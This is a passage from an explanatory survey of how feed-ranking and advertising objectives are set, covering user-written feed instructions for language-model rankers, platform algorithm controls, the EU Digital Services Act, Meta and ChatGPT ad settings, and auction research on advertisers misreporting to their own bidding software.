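The recognition test shows that a person's slider settings still have a noticeable effect after passing through the language model to the list on the screen. If people couldn't tell their own feed from X's, the sliders would make no noticeable difference. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues treat recognition as necessary for saying that a feed reflects someone's settings, but they don't claim that it captures everything about alignment.

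The test shows only whether participants can tell which feed matches the settings, not whether anybody is better off. They could have recognised a feed full of the things they most dislike just as easily, or recognised a feed as caring and wise and still found it dull. The accuracy figures also don't measure whether people would keep using such a feed.

A feed may also help users who fail to recognise it. A person who sets eight sliders may get a slightly kinder and more useful feed without being able to pick it out from 20 posts. The drop from 72.6% to 61.5% is a problem for people who want to check that their settings work, but the feed's benefit might well have risen as users described their wishes more fully.

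Each of these experiments took place in a single session. To measure benefit, researchers would have to let people use both feeds for longer and ask them afterwards which they were glad to have had. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say that only a longer study could show whether people would choose a value-ranked feed over X's own. They add that X might learn from what people clicked in the new feed and start promoting similar posts, which could make the two rankings more alike.

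Another risk is that people will use the sliders to shut out values they oppose. The researchers suggest limiting how far any user can raise or lower a value, for example to within a range set by other users' feeds. With such a limit, the platform would again partly set the weights, though it could at least publish the rule.

### Alexandria's library of 78 values

Nineteen values may be too few for people to say what they want. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) instead collected as many as they could. They started with 145 values from six published frameworks, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a list drawn up for recommender systems. They dropped those that a reader couldn't identify in a single post and merged those that often appeared together, which left 78. Some of these, such as "Equality", are values in the ordinary sense, while others, such as "Spam, Reposts,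 Bots", are closer to types of content.

Alexandria is a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed in five to ten seconds while they use it. It uses the same kind of weighted sum, but a language model rates each value only as absent, weak or strong (0, 1 or 2). When checked against human raters, the model was right 81% of the time about whether a value was present.

The researchers interviewed 12 people who tried one of the six frameworks and then the full library, and ten preferred the library. Everyone tried them in that order, so some of the preference may have come from practice. In a separate experiment, 257 people used either the full library or a single framework and had ten minutes to adjust it and read their feeds. Those with the full library set weights on an average of 49% of the values, or about 38 each. They raised values such as cheerfulness, usefulness and quality,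 and lowered others such as spam.

The weight people gave a value depended on which other values they could choose. People who had only the framework containing "Equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, but people with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues think the second group replaced it with more precise choices, such as tolerance or compassion. "Adherence to norms" went from 0.06, which is close to indifference, to −0.30 with the full library. If a platform used the first group's weights to measure how much its users care about equality, the result would partly reflect which values it had offered them. The order in which values are shown may matter too, since the most widely used value in the library was one of the five that the extension showed first.

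Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that the drawback of Alexandria's breadth is that the library doesn't record which values support or oppose each other. Someone can therefore raise two conflicting values without being told. A designer using Schwartz's circle could warn them. The sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built didn't give this warning either, and people showed only a weak tendency to avoid raising opposing values together. Kolluri and colleagues didn't test whether people could recognise the feeds they had built. Given how much recognition fell when people moved a second slider in the later experiments, someone who has set 38 weights probably can't tell what effect most of them have.

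Even 78 values did not cover everything people wanted. Among people with a single framework, 84 named something they had looked for and not found. The full library had a counterpart for 55 of these requests, but not for others, such as wealth or queerness. Kim and colleagues say more generally that fixed categories let researchers compare people but may not match how people would describe what matters to them.

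## Users describing the feed they want, and the controls platforms offer

A language model lets people describe a feed in their own words instead of setting weights on a fixed list of values. Someone can ask for climate research without the arguments about it, even if no designer thought of a slider for that. The system still has to turn the request into a score for every post, and the person needs a way to tell whether the resulting feed matches what they asked for.

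### From a sentence to a ranking

El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, built a feed service for Bluesky that works in four stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the request and proposes sources, such as accounts, hashtags and searches, along with rules about what to include or limit. The user can edit all of these.
2. The system collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days, and then looks for new ones every half hour.
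3. The model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules. A post of a kind the user strongly prefers gets 8 to 10. A post that breaks a "never show" rule gets 0, and the system removes it.
4. The system orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, with weights that depend on which of four presets the user picks.

Popularity here means likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies. Bonsai combines the three measures with a weighted Borda count, which gives each post points for its rank on each measure and adds up the points using the weights. With three posts, first place on a measure could earn 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

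| Post | Relevance score | Age | Popularity | Total with 60% of the weight on relevance, 20% on each of the others | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 20 hours | 18 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| B | 6 | 1 hour | 80 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| C | 8 | 5 hours | 5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

Post A fits the request best and ranks first when relevance has most of the weight. With equal weights, Post B ranks first because it is new and other people have engaged with it, even though it fits the request least. Someone who writes a request to avoid engagement-based ranking can therefore reintroduce some of it through the last setting.

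In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan give the language model a smaller role. Their system, also for Bluesky, turns a written request into suggested rules, such as excluding football or raising posts about design. A rule takes effect only once the user accepts it, and a fixed formula ranks the posts. The model also labels posts by topic, so a rule about football can apply to a post that never uses the word. Bonsai's model can assess qualities that are hard to write as a rule, such as tone, but Pilot makes it easier to find out why a post appeared.

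### Fifteen people with Bonsai

In the summer of 2025, 15 Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days, with interviews before and after. They built 36 feeds, of which 20 combined several topics and 15 included instructions to exclude something, such as politics or outrage. Some users were relieved that they could like or reply to a post without worrying about how that would affect their feed.

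Four participants put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were content with roughly the feed they first got. The other six found their first feed inadequate and either stopped using it or built a different one. One of these six had asked for posts by local people and by accounts that their contacts followed. Bonsai had no location data and could not search the participant's contacts, but it still produced suggestions. Unlike a menu, a text box accepts any request without showing people what the system can do.

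El Malki and colleagues also had seven people judge 420 posts against the instructions used to select them. The judges rated 70% as relevant or better, 16% as irrelevant and 7% as posts the system should have excluded. At that rate, a list of 20 posts would include four or five that were irrelevant or should have been excluded.

Some participants were uncomfortable writing their preferences down. One wanted to see less about a political conflict but felt it was wrong to say so, since the people living through it couldn't tune it out. Another disliked writing the rules for an echo chamber, even though they knew any feed can become one.

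All but one of the participants were academics, and the study had no comparison group. It is good evidence of how keen users build a feed, but it doesn't show whether the result is better than they could have got with keyword filters.

### Interviewing people before building the feed

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with a comparison group. They suspected that people leave out important details when they describe a feed. One participant asked for scores and trade rumours without naming any sports, and got a feed mostly about soccer, which they didn't want.

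The researchers asked 400 US users of X to describe a feed in a text box. A language model then interviewed a random half of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what qualities the posts should have. The other half wrote a second description using a short checklist of similar subjects. For each description, the system searched up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, removed irrelevant ones, then rated the rest. These steps were separate because, when given a single combined instruction, the system had rated posts on forbidden topics highly if they had the right tone. Participants then compared the top 20 posts from their first and second descriptions, side by side and in random order.

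| How people made the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Checklist | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview did better than the checklist by a modest but statistically significant margin. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in their first feed. In a list of 20 posts, they liked about one more and disliked about one fewer. They rated even their first feed lower than the checklist group rated theirs, so the interview also seems to have made people pickier.

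An interview can also produce too many requirements. One participant who wanted Star Wars posts got more of them from the first feed than from the interview feed, because the extra preferences had diluted the main one. Others found the interview feed repetitive. The interviewing model has no information about which posts exist, so it can help someone specify a feed that no existing posts match. Popowski and colleagues suggest searching a larger pool or telling people when suitable posts run out. They asked for opinions only once, right after people had built the feeds, so the preference they found might not last.

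### Seeing what a rule did

Goyal and colleagues first watched seven people use an early version of Pilot for about an hour each. This version could filter or weight posts only by author and keyword. One person wanted less politics but couldn't find keywords that captured it, so they lowered the priority of particular authors instead. The researchers then added the language-model features and compared three versions in a study with ten people, two of whom had also tried the early version.

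| | Basic | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Preference buttons on each post | Also filters, written requests and an editable list of preferences | Also clickable topics, weights, explanations and a history |
| Could predict the effect of a change | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Trusted the system's interpretation | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Found that controls interfered with reading | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

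More controls didn't necessarily mean more effort. Four people found a simpler version more demanding than one with more controls, mainly because it took more work when something went wrong. The middle version showed people their rules but not the rules' effects. The full version showed how each rule affected the feed and let people return to an earlier state. One participant emptied the feed by excluding a dietary keyword, and could fix it by switching the rule to match by meaning.

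Goyal and colleagues conclude from interviews and ratings that people's experience depended more on whether they could verify and repair the results than on how many controls they had. That is plausible, and the dip in trust for the middle version fits it, but a dip of two or three people is weak evidence. Everyone used the basic version first, and all the testing took place in one sitting. The order of the other two versions seems to have mattered too. Three of the five people who used the middle version before the full one preferred the middle one, while four of the five who used the full version first preferred the full one.

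With the full version, nine people still used the buttons on posts and only four wrote a request. Quick reactions leave behind rules that can combine in ways the person didn't intend. Goyal and colleagues call the resulting clean-up work "preference debt". One participant expected to spoil their feed with the buttons and visit the settings every few days to repair it.

Six of the ten participants wanted more variety, balance or novelty, but no version let them ask for it directly. This was because each rule applied to one kind of post, while variety depends on the whole list. One participant wanted their instructions not to apply to about a tenth of the feed.

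### Asking for topics and asking for outcomes

If a user asks for more gardening posts, a language model can check whether each post qualifies by reading it. But a request such as "leave me better informed" is about a change in the reader, which the model can't observe in a post, so it has to rely on features of the post that make that change likely.

One participant in Popowski and colleagues' experiment asked for unbiased, reliable news. The interview produced a scoring guide that gave top marks for verified facts, brief background and a link to a reputable source, and penalised alarmist phrasing. These are sensible proxies, but a feed could follow the guide perfectly while reporting the same event 20 times, and nobody measured whether the participant learned anything.

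To optimise for how informed its readers are, a platform would need to measure it, perhaps with a weekly quiz. If a reader answers 60% of questions correctly with one feed and 70% with another, distinguishing the feeds under the two-standard-error rule takes about 180 answers with each. At ten questions a week, that is 18 weeks per feed. Combining many readers' answers would be quicker, but would show which feed works best on average, not which suits this reader. The quiz would also be a proxy, since it covers only what its writers consider worth knowing.

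Some outcomes are easier to measure. A person who wants to feel calmer after reading can report whether they do. But writing that wish into a text box isn't enough, because the platform also has to ask whether they feel calmer and use the answers in the ranking.

### The case for written instructions

Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (*Improving social media for democratic discourse*, 2026) propose that people tune their feeds by giving a language model written instructions. The settings would keep an editable log of these instructions, with up and down buttons beside each one for users to press if the feed changed too much or too little. The proposal is part of a collection of ideas for better social media that a neuroscience lab at Columbia University published in October 2026.

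They argue that people often engage with low-quality, "addictive" content out of habit, and a system that learns from engagement then shows them more of it. Instructions let users reduce such content in line with their "conscious goals". In terms of the impulsive and reflective selves, an instruction lets the reflective self influence the feed.

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives another reason for feeds to follow users' instructions. Someone whose friend might be seriously ill could spend two weeks reading about the disease. If the friend's test results are reassuring, the person loses interest, but the feed may keep showing material about the disease.

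The only difficulty Cheng and colleagues list is that reliable systems of this kind could be hard to build. Another is that behaviour may outweigh an instruction if the platform counts both. Suppose someone's habits give celebrity videos a score of 0.30 and woodworking videos 0.12. If an instruction to show fewer celebrity videos halves their score to 0.15, those videos still rank first. The person could press the down button again, but every celebrity video they watch in the meantime may push the score back up.

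Written requests can be as impulsive as clicks, as when someone asks for gossip at midnight. Considered requests can be wrong too. Film viewers, for example, asked for more diversity than they seemed to enjoy. People might also use instructions to shut out views they oppose, which worried a few of Bonsai's users. Instructions don't help people who never write any, and that may include many who scroll out of habit.

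This suggests treating a user's instruction as evidence to check later, for example by asking them after a month whether their feed has improved. But it doesn't make engagement a better guide to what people want on reflection.

### What the large platforms offer

By late 2026, several large services let people type what they want to see, mostly as topics.

| Service and control | What a person can ask for |
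|---|---|
| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | More or less of a topic |
| Threads, "Dear Algo" | More or less of a topic, for three days |
| Facebook, "Your Algorithm" | Interests and feedback in the person's own words |
| TikTok, "Manage Topics" and keyword filters | Adjustments by topic or keyword |
| Bluesky, custom feeds | Any feed that a user or developer has published |

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced topic controls for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025. By June 2026 they also covered the main feed. People can see a summary of the topics Instagram has inferred, and a post may carry a label such as "From Running" to show which interest led to it. This gives people a limited form of the checking that Pilot's users valued. Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people can't use the controls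 to ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can describe the feed they want in a public post beginning "Dear Algo". Others can repost it to apply the same preferences to their own feeds, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) reports that Threads added another tool, "Your Algo", in June 2026. Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) reports that Facebook's version followed in October. Meta combines Facebook users' instructions with its existing ranking signals.

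Meta's *User Control* lists many other settings across its apps. People can hide posts containing chosen words, pause suggested posts for 30 days, limit political recommendations or set a daily time reminder. None of the listed settings lets them choose what the ranked feed optimises for. The chronological feed comes closest, because it orders posts by time instead of by predictions, but it offers no other goal. The time reminder addresses one outcome, time spent, but does not change how posts are ranked.

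Bluesky users can set a feed's objective by building a custom feed and deciding how it ranks posts. Popowski and colleagues report that tens of thousands of these feeds are publicly available, some with tens of thousands of users. Most people who use a custom feed adopt an objective that someone else chose.

Instagram and Meta give no usage figures in these announcements. A Social Media Today journalist expects few people to use Instagram's manual controls. A quarter of MovieLens users tried another algorithm, but MovieLens users were probably keener than most people scrolling through videos. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use while its ranking stays the same. To rule that out, an outsider would need to know how many people write instructions and how much a typical instruction changes what they see.

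### What EU law requires

Two articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act deal with these options. Article 27 applies to online platforms other than those run by small companies. A platform that uses a recommender must explain the recommender's main parameters in plain language in its terms and conditions. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters. If the platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, through a control they can easily reach from where the ranked content appears.

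Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests or likely behaviour. A platform or search engine counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated it.

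Articles 27 and 38 let the platform choose what its feed optimises for. Article 27 requires a company to disclose the options it has, but not to create any. Article 38 restricts the data that one option can use, and the company can keep its profiled feed as the default. A chronological feed meets the Article 38 requirement, but so could a list of the videos that the audience as a whole watches longest, which would be the same for every user and still optimise for engagement.

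### Recommenders from outside suppliers

Neither article requires platforms to let other companies do the ranking. Supporters of "middleware" want this, so that people could keep their social network account and choose a recommender from a separate supplier. Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025), in *Decoupled Recommender Systems*, simulated such a market using data on 600 film viewers.

About 10% of the simulated viewers were fans of westerns. The researchers exaggerated the difference in taste, multiplying the fans' interest in westerns by four and cutting everyone else's to a quarter. In one version, a single mainstream recommender served everyone. In the others, viewers could switch once a month to a recommender that offered only westerns. Under one switching rule, a viewer kept a running score for their recommender:

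new score = (β × old score + value of the latest list) / (1 + β)

and left if the score was below 0.04 at the end of the month. With β at 4, a viewer whose score is 0.06 and who then gets lists worth only 0.01 would drop to 0.05, 0.042 and 0.036. A single bad list isn't enough to make this viewer leave, but three in a row are.

The second recommender made western fans much better off and left other viewers slightly worse off, probably because some of them tried it and got poor results. The supplier of westerns also seemed to gain, though the results varied too much between runs to say how much. Suppliers of mainstream films lost out because western fans were no longer a captive audience.

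The simulation supports the idea that one recommender can serve minority tastes badly and that a specialist can help. It provides less evidence about choosing objectives, because both recommenders matched films to the genres people had clicked on and differed mainly in the films they offered. Buhayh and colleagues also acknowledge that the setting is artificial, with one niche, one alternative and viewers who must pick a film every day even if they like none of them.

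Simulated viewers know how much each list is worth to them and switch when it is worth too little. Real people may not notice when a list falls short, and Cheng and colleagues, who also propose a marketplace of recommenders, expect few people to switch without clear benefits. They suggest showing people feeds from different algorithms side by side. That would make the differences visible, but the feed that looks most attractive at a glance could also be the hardest to stop scrolling.

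Outside suppliers would need an income too. In the simulation, they charge film providers ten times as much for a click as for a showing. A real supplier paid this way would have much the same reason to seek clicks as the platform it replaced. Buhayh and colleagues leave other business models for later study.

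## When the stated objective is not the advertiser's own

Film viewers who set weights on their recommendations asked for more diversity than they seemed to enjoy. Advertisers' settings can also be a poor guide to what they want, even with money at stake. An advertiser may misunderstand the options, leave a preselected one in place, or enter a false number on purpose because it brings a better result.

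### From eleven objectives to six

In December 2021, Meta announced a shorter list of campaign objectives because advertisers were struggling with the old one. In *Simplifying campaign objectives with Outcome-Driven Ad Experiences*, a post on the company's developer blog, Liu (2021) wrote that advertisers "do not understand which Objectives to select" to get the outcome they want. Meta had no consistent rule for what counted as an objective, and several options did much the same thing. Liu gave no figures for how many advertisers chose the wrong objective, and the post was also arguing for a redesign.

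Some of the old objectives, such as video views and messages, named things Meta could count rather than what a business was trying to achieve. *How to Create Facebook Ad Campaigns With ODAX* (Sonnenberg, 2022) gives the example of a firm that collected enquiries through a form on its own website. "Lead generation" seemed to describe the firm's goal, but it covered only Meta's own forms, automated chats and phone calls, so the firm had to choose "conversions".

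| New objective | Old objectives it replaced | Some of the performance goals it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Brand awareness, reach | Reach, ad recall, impressions |
| Traffic | Traffic | Link clicks, landing page views, impressions |
| Engagement | Engagement, video views, messages | Page likes, video views, link clicks |
| Leads | Lead generation | Leads, leads likely to buy, link clicks |
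| App promotion | App installs | Installs, actions in the app, link clicks |
| Sales | Conversions, catalogue sales | Conversions, value of conversions, link clicks |

The remaining old objective, store traffic, was not on the new list at first. *An update to ad objectives* (Wei, 2023) told developers to set up such campaigns under "awareness" and optimise them for reach. A shop that wanted visitors therefore had to ask Meta to show its ad to as many people as possible, whether or not they were likely to come.

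### The setting that affects delivery

The table's last column matters more than its first, because the performance goal, also called the optimisation goal, is the separate setting that determines what Meta's system maximises. Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta Campaign Objectives*, a guide for advertisers, explains that choosing "sales" and then "impressions" leads to the same delivery as choosing "traffic" and then "impressions". The objective only limits which performance goals are available, and it doesn't limit them much. Link clicks are available under five of the six objectives, and Jon Loomer Digital's *21 Performance Goals* counts 71 ways of reaching 21 goals.

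The shop selling running shoes could therefore choose "sales" and then "link clicks", and Meta's system would favour the person who clicks often and rarely buys, even though the campaign would still be called a sales campaign. In Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiments, switching from purchases to clicks typically raised the cost of each extra customer by 31%, though advertisers who choose clicks out of confusion might lose more or less.

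Defaults offer some protection. Meta fills in a performance goal to match the objective. Under the old "conversions" objective, the default was conversions on the advertiser's website, so an advertiser who chose the right objective and changed nothing else got a sensible goal. The shorter list of objectives makes the first choice easier, but as Sonnenberg points out, it also moves many of the details into later settings.

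Experienced advertisers sometimes choose an objective that doesn't describe their aim. A Jon Loomer Digital guide suggests deciding on the performance goal first and then finding an objective that offers it. To attract people who will read a blog post, the guide recommends "engagement" with a custom event that records signs of careful reading, because the goals under "traffic" bring in clicks of any quality. These advertisers know what they want, but their campaign objectives would mislead anyone trying to infer it.

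Even programmers can find it hard to tell what such a setting does. The objective in Google Ads mainly guides campaign setup. But in *Marketing Objective Setup for a Campaign via API* (2022), a thread on a Google developer forum, a developer reported that their ad hardly ran unless they chose "Brand awareness and reach". One anecdote isn't enough to establish that the setting affects delivery.

Meta now also offers a chat assistant that advises advertisers as they create ads. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* that the company is giving the assistant more memory, including of "the goals you've described". Advertisers may find it easier to describe a goal in a sentence than to pick one from a menu. But the campaign will still need a performance goal that Meta can count, so the shop that wants visitors may again end up with a campaign optimised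 for reach.

### What Advantage+ leaves to the advertiser

Even an advertiser who understands every setting may have few left to choose. Advantage+ is a set of Meta tools that automate a campaign. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and materials such as pictures and text. Meta's system then chooses who sees which version of the ad, where it appears and at what price.

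Meta classes a campaign as Advantage+ only if it meets three conditions. First, the advertiser must set one budget for the whole campaign, which the system divides among the sets of ads. Second, the advertiser must let the system look beyond the audience they name. The system then treats most of the advertiser's audience settings as suggestions, although location and minimum age remain firm limits. Third, the advertiser must allow the ads to appear anywhere on Meta's services and partner apps. A campaign that excludes any of these places doesn't count as Advantage+, unless the exclusion is set for the whole account.

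Meta has also removed some controls. In January 2025, it stopped letting advertisers exclude people by detailed characteristics such as interests. In February 2026, it told developers that the new campaign structure had no equivalent of the existing-customer budget cap, which had let advertisers limit how much of their budget they spent on reaching people who had already bought from them.

Advertisers have good reason to hand over these decisions. Apple's 2021 restrictions removed much of the data that connected ads with purchases, and estimating the missing links takes more data than any one advertiser has. Advertisers' own restrictions can also be mistaken, as when a shop excludes people it wrongly believes will never buy. When Meta launched its automated shopping campaigns in August 2022, it reported that they had cut the cost per purchase by 12% in 15 randomised comparisons with advertisers'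 usual campaigns. It later reported that ads performed 22% better without detailed exclusions.

Both figures are Meta's own, and a lower cost per purchase doesn't show who the buyers were. Suppose a shop pays $50 per purchase and half its buyers are new, so each new customer costs $100. Automation cuts the cost per purchase by 12%, to $44. If the share of new customers falls to 44%, a new customer still costs $100, and if it falls to 40%, the cost rises to $110. The shop's results page would show a 12% saving in either case. Some of the purchases might also have happened without the ad.

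The customer cap let this shop act on a preference that the purchase count leaves out. Without the cap, the shop has to build the preference into the event it chooses, for instance by optimising for first purchases. That works only if the shop can tell Meta which customers are new and has enough of them for the system to learn from. Automation therefore suits an advertiser whose chosen event covers everything it cares about better than one that had relied on limits to cover the rest.

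### Bidding without a cost limit

Meta advises advertisers to decide whether they want to maximise profit or growth, but neither is among its six objectives. Advertisers express that preference mainly through their budget and bidding settings, where the platform may also have made a choice for them.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced automated bidding to ChatGPT Ads, called "Maximize results", and preselected it for eligible new ad groups. It bids for as many clicks or conversions as the budget will buy, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee what they will cost. At the time, advertisers could limit their bids by switching to manual bidding. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups*, found no way to switch a whole account at once, so advertisers would have to remember to do it in every new ad group.

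Other platforms had long offered similar strategies, but Rijo objects to making one the default in such a young market. Advertisers can judge a strategy that ignores cost if they know what a reasonable cost would be, but most businesses had only been able to buy ChatGPT ads themselves since May.

That inexperience is also an argument for the default, because a newcomer who doesn't know the going price can't choose a sensible maximum bid either. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) notes that advertisers often fix a budget beforehand and then try to get as much as possible for it. They can also check more easily whether software met that goal than whether it made the best trade-off between value and cost. The default may be the right objective for these firms. Meta's *Campaign*, a reference page for developers, recommends the company's equivalent strategy to advertisers who care most about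 cost efficiency, but warns that average costs may be less stable.

In November, OpenAI replaced maximum bids with average cost targets for new campaigns. Automated bidding remained available under the new name "intelligent bidding". Schwartz quotes the company's advice to base targets on recent actual costs. An advertiser who instead re-enters an old maximum bid as a target could lose a lot of money.

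Suppose a shop makes $50 from each sale before advertising costs and has a budget of $390. Seven sales are available, at advertising costs of $20, $30, $40, $60, $70, $80 and $90, and the system buys the cheapest first.

| Setting | Sales | Advertising cost | Gain after advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum bid of $50 | 3 | $90 | $60 |
| Average target of $50 | 6 | $300 | $0 |
| Average target of $30 | 3 | $90 | $60 |
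| No cost limit | 7 | $390 | −$40 |

If the shop re-enters its $50 maximum bid as a target, it loses all its profit. Using its recent average cost of $30 as the target preserves the old result.

With no cost limit, the shop loses $40, although it gets more sales than under any other setting. With a budget of $90, it would have bought only the three profitable sales. A shop that wants profit can therefore use the automated setting safely if it chooses the right budget, but to choose it, the shop must know roughly how much the sales will cost.

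### Exaggerating to one's own bidding software

An advertiser who understands all the settings may still have a reason to enter a false value. People who bid directly in a second-price auction, where the runner-up's bid sets the price, do best to bid their true value. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, show that when each advertiser instead gives a value to software that learns how to bid, an advertiser can gain by misreporting that value.

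The bidding programs are "regret-minimising", meaning that over many auctions each does nearly as well, on average, as if it had used the best single bid every time. Each program starts by trying a wide range of bids and gradually favours those that have earned more. It never bids above the value its user reported.

Suppose an impression is worth $4 to advertiser A and $5 to advertiser B, and their programs compete for thousands of identical impressions. If A reports $4, A's program soon loses every auction and A gains nothing.

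If A reports $10 instead, A's program learns to bid above $5 and soon wins every time. B's program now earns nothing whatever it bids, so it doesn't learn to favour $5 over $1, and its bids stay scattered between zero and $5. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, scaled to these amounts, the winner pays about $2.70 on average, so A gains about $1.30 per impression by exaggerating. The impressions go to the advertiser who values them less, and the platform earns less than B's $5.

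An advertiser doesn't gain by exaggerating its value in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. A's program has a reason to bid as little as it can and still win. If its bids fall below $5, B's program can win at a profit and learns to bid more, so the two end up bidding close to $5. A would win by reporting $10, but would pay about $5 for something worth $4. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, for a broad class of learning programs, advertisers do best in this auction by reporting their true value, provided the pattern of bids stabilises.

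The proof covers two bidders and a single ad space. With two spaces of different quality, advertisers can also gain from false reports in a first-price auction. If both value a click equally, one gains by exaggerating as much as possible and the other by reporting about 54% of the true value. The platform's share of the total value then falls from 31%, when both are honest, to 11%.

Exaggerating is also risky. If B reports $9 instead of $5, A pays about $4.50 or more on average and loses money on every impression. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the platform's losses to be smaller in real auctions, where there are more advertisers and their values vary. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), they find that users in other strategic situations generally have some incentive to misreport to their own software. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) adds that if such programs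 could pay one another, the advertiser with the highest value could gain by paying the others to bid nothing.

### Understating a budget

Advertisers who use automated bidding often enter a budget or a cost target instead of the value of an impression. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) examines whether advertisers could gain by misstating these limits. Two of its three authors worked at Google.

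One of their examples has two advertisers and four ad spaces, each sold in a second-price auction. A's true budget is $20 and B's is $49. It rests on these assumptions:

- Both advertisers want as much value as possible within their budgets and don't care about money left over.
- Each program knows what every space is worth to its advertiser and multiplies all these values by one number, no higher than 1, to get its bids.
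- The programs keep adjusting until neither can win more within its reported budget.

The table shows where the bids can settle if A reports the true budget, and where they can settle if A reports only $10.

| Ad space | Worth to A | Worth to B | Bids if A reports $20 | Bids if A reports $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.10 | $1 | A $1.47, B $0.91 | A $2.10, B $0.22 |
| 2 | $40 | $20 | A $28.00, B $18.20 | A $40.00, B $4.35 |
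| 3 | $30 | $25 | A $21.00, B $22.75 | A $30.00, B $5.43 |
| 4 | $20 | $100 | A $14.00, B $91.00 | A $20.00, B $21.74 |

With the honest report, A wins spaces 1 and 2, worth $42.10, and pays B's bids of $0.91 and $18.20, or $19.11 in total. When A falsely reports having half as much money, it wins spaces 1, 2 and 3 for $10. These are worth $72.10, which is 71% more than the spaces it wins with the honest report.

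The false report works because it changes where B's program settles. With $10, A can keep spaces 1 and 2 only if B bids low. But B can win space 3 with low bids only if A bids even lower, and then B can also afford space 2 and takes it. The old division is therefore no longer stable, and in the only stable one, A bids the full value of every space. Winning both spaces 3 and 4 would then cost B $50, a dollar more than its budget, so B takes only space 4.

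A could also have won three spaces with the honest report. If A's program bids full worth and B's bids 30% of it, A pays $13.80 for spaces 1 to 3 and neither program can afford to win more. The false report rules out the worse of the two results that an honest report can lead to.

### Misstating a cost target

Alimohammadi and colleagues give a similar example for cost targets. An advertiser willing to pay up to 60 cents per dollar of value may win one space worth $40. If it claims that its limit is 40 cents, it may win two spaces worth $70.

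Liaw and Zhu (2025), who both work at Google, think this kind of comparison is too strict in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*. An auction passes the original test only if the worst result of an honest report is at least as good as the best result of a false one. Liaw and Zhu instead compare the worst result of an honest report with the worst result of a false one, and the best with the best. They prove that, on either comparison, an advertiser in a second-price auction can't gain by understating a cost target, though the proof covers only two advertisers when each program must use a single multiplier.

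The two papers also allow different bids. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that the 40-cent report must result in the advertiser winning two spaces, which is true if the advertiser's program never bids below a space's full worth. Liaw and Zhu allow lower bids, so the advertiser can win as many as two spaces or none with either report. Understating the target no longer has a clear advantage in this example.

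Their proofs don't cover budgets. In the budget example, even an advertiser who always expects the worst would do better to report $10, as long as neither program bids above full worth.

Switching to first-price auctions wouldn't remove the problem. Kolumbus and Nisan find that reporting honestly is best in these auctions when advertisers report a value, but Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that advertisers can sometimes gain by misreporting budgets or cost targets. Honest reporting is best again if each program has to use a single multiplier in a first-price auction, although advertisers might then gain by splitting one campaign into several. The incentive to misreport is also weaker when competition for every ad space is intense. In the budget example, space 4 is worth five times as much to B as to A, so A's program has little reason to compete for it.

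These results are hard to apply to a real account. ChatGPT Ads uses a form of second-price auction, but an advertiser there doesn't know its rivals' budgets or what each impression is worth to them, so it can't work out which false budget would help. If the rivals' software doesn't react, a smaller budget just buys fewer ads. None of these papers measures how often advertisers misreport.

An advertiser may also choose a cost target for reasons unrelated to what a sale is worth. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite work by Mehta and Perlroth showing that a firm seeking profit may prefer to give its bidding software a target if it fears the platform will later change the auction rules. The shop with seven available sales had a simpler reason. Each sale was worth $50 to it, but it entered $30 because a higher target would have led it to buy sales at a loss.

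## How the choice of objective affects who sees an advertisement

An advertiser's choice of objective influences who sees an ad, even if the advertiser sets no limits on age, gender or interests. The platform chooses who sees the ad from among the people the advertiser's targeting allows, a step called ad delivery. If the objective is conversions, the platform looks for people it predicts will convert, and it may predict this more often for one group than another.

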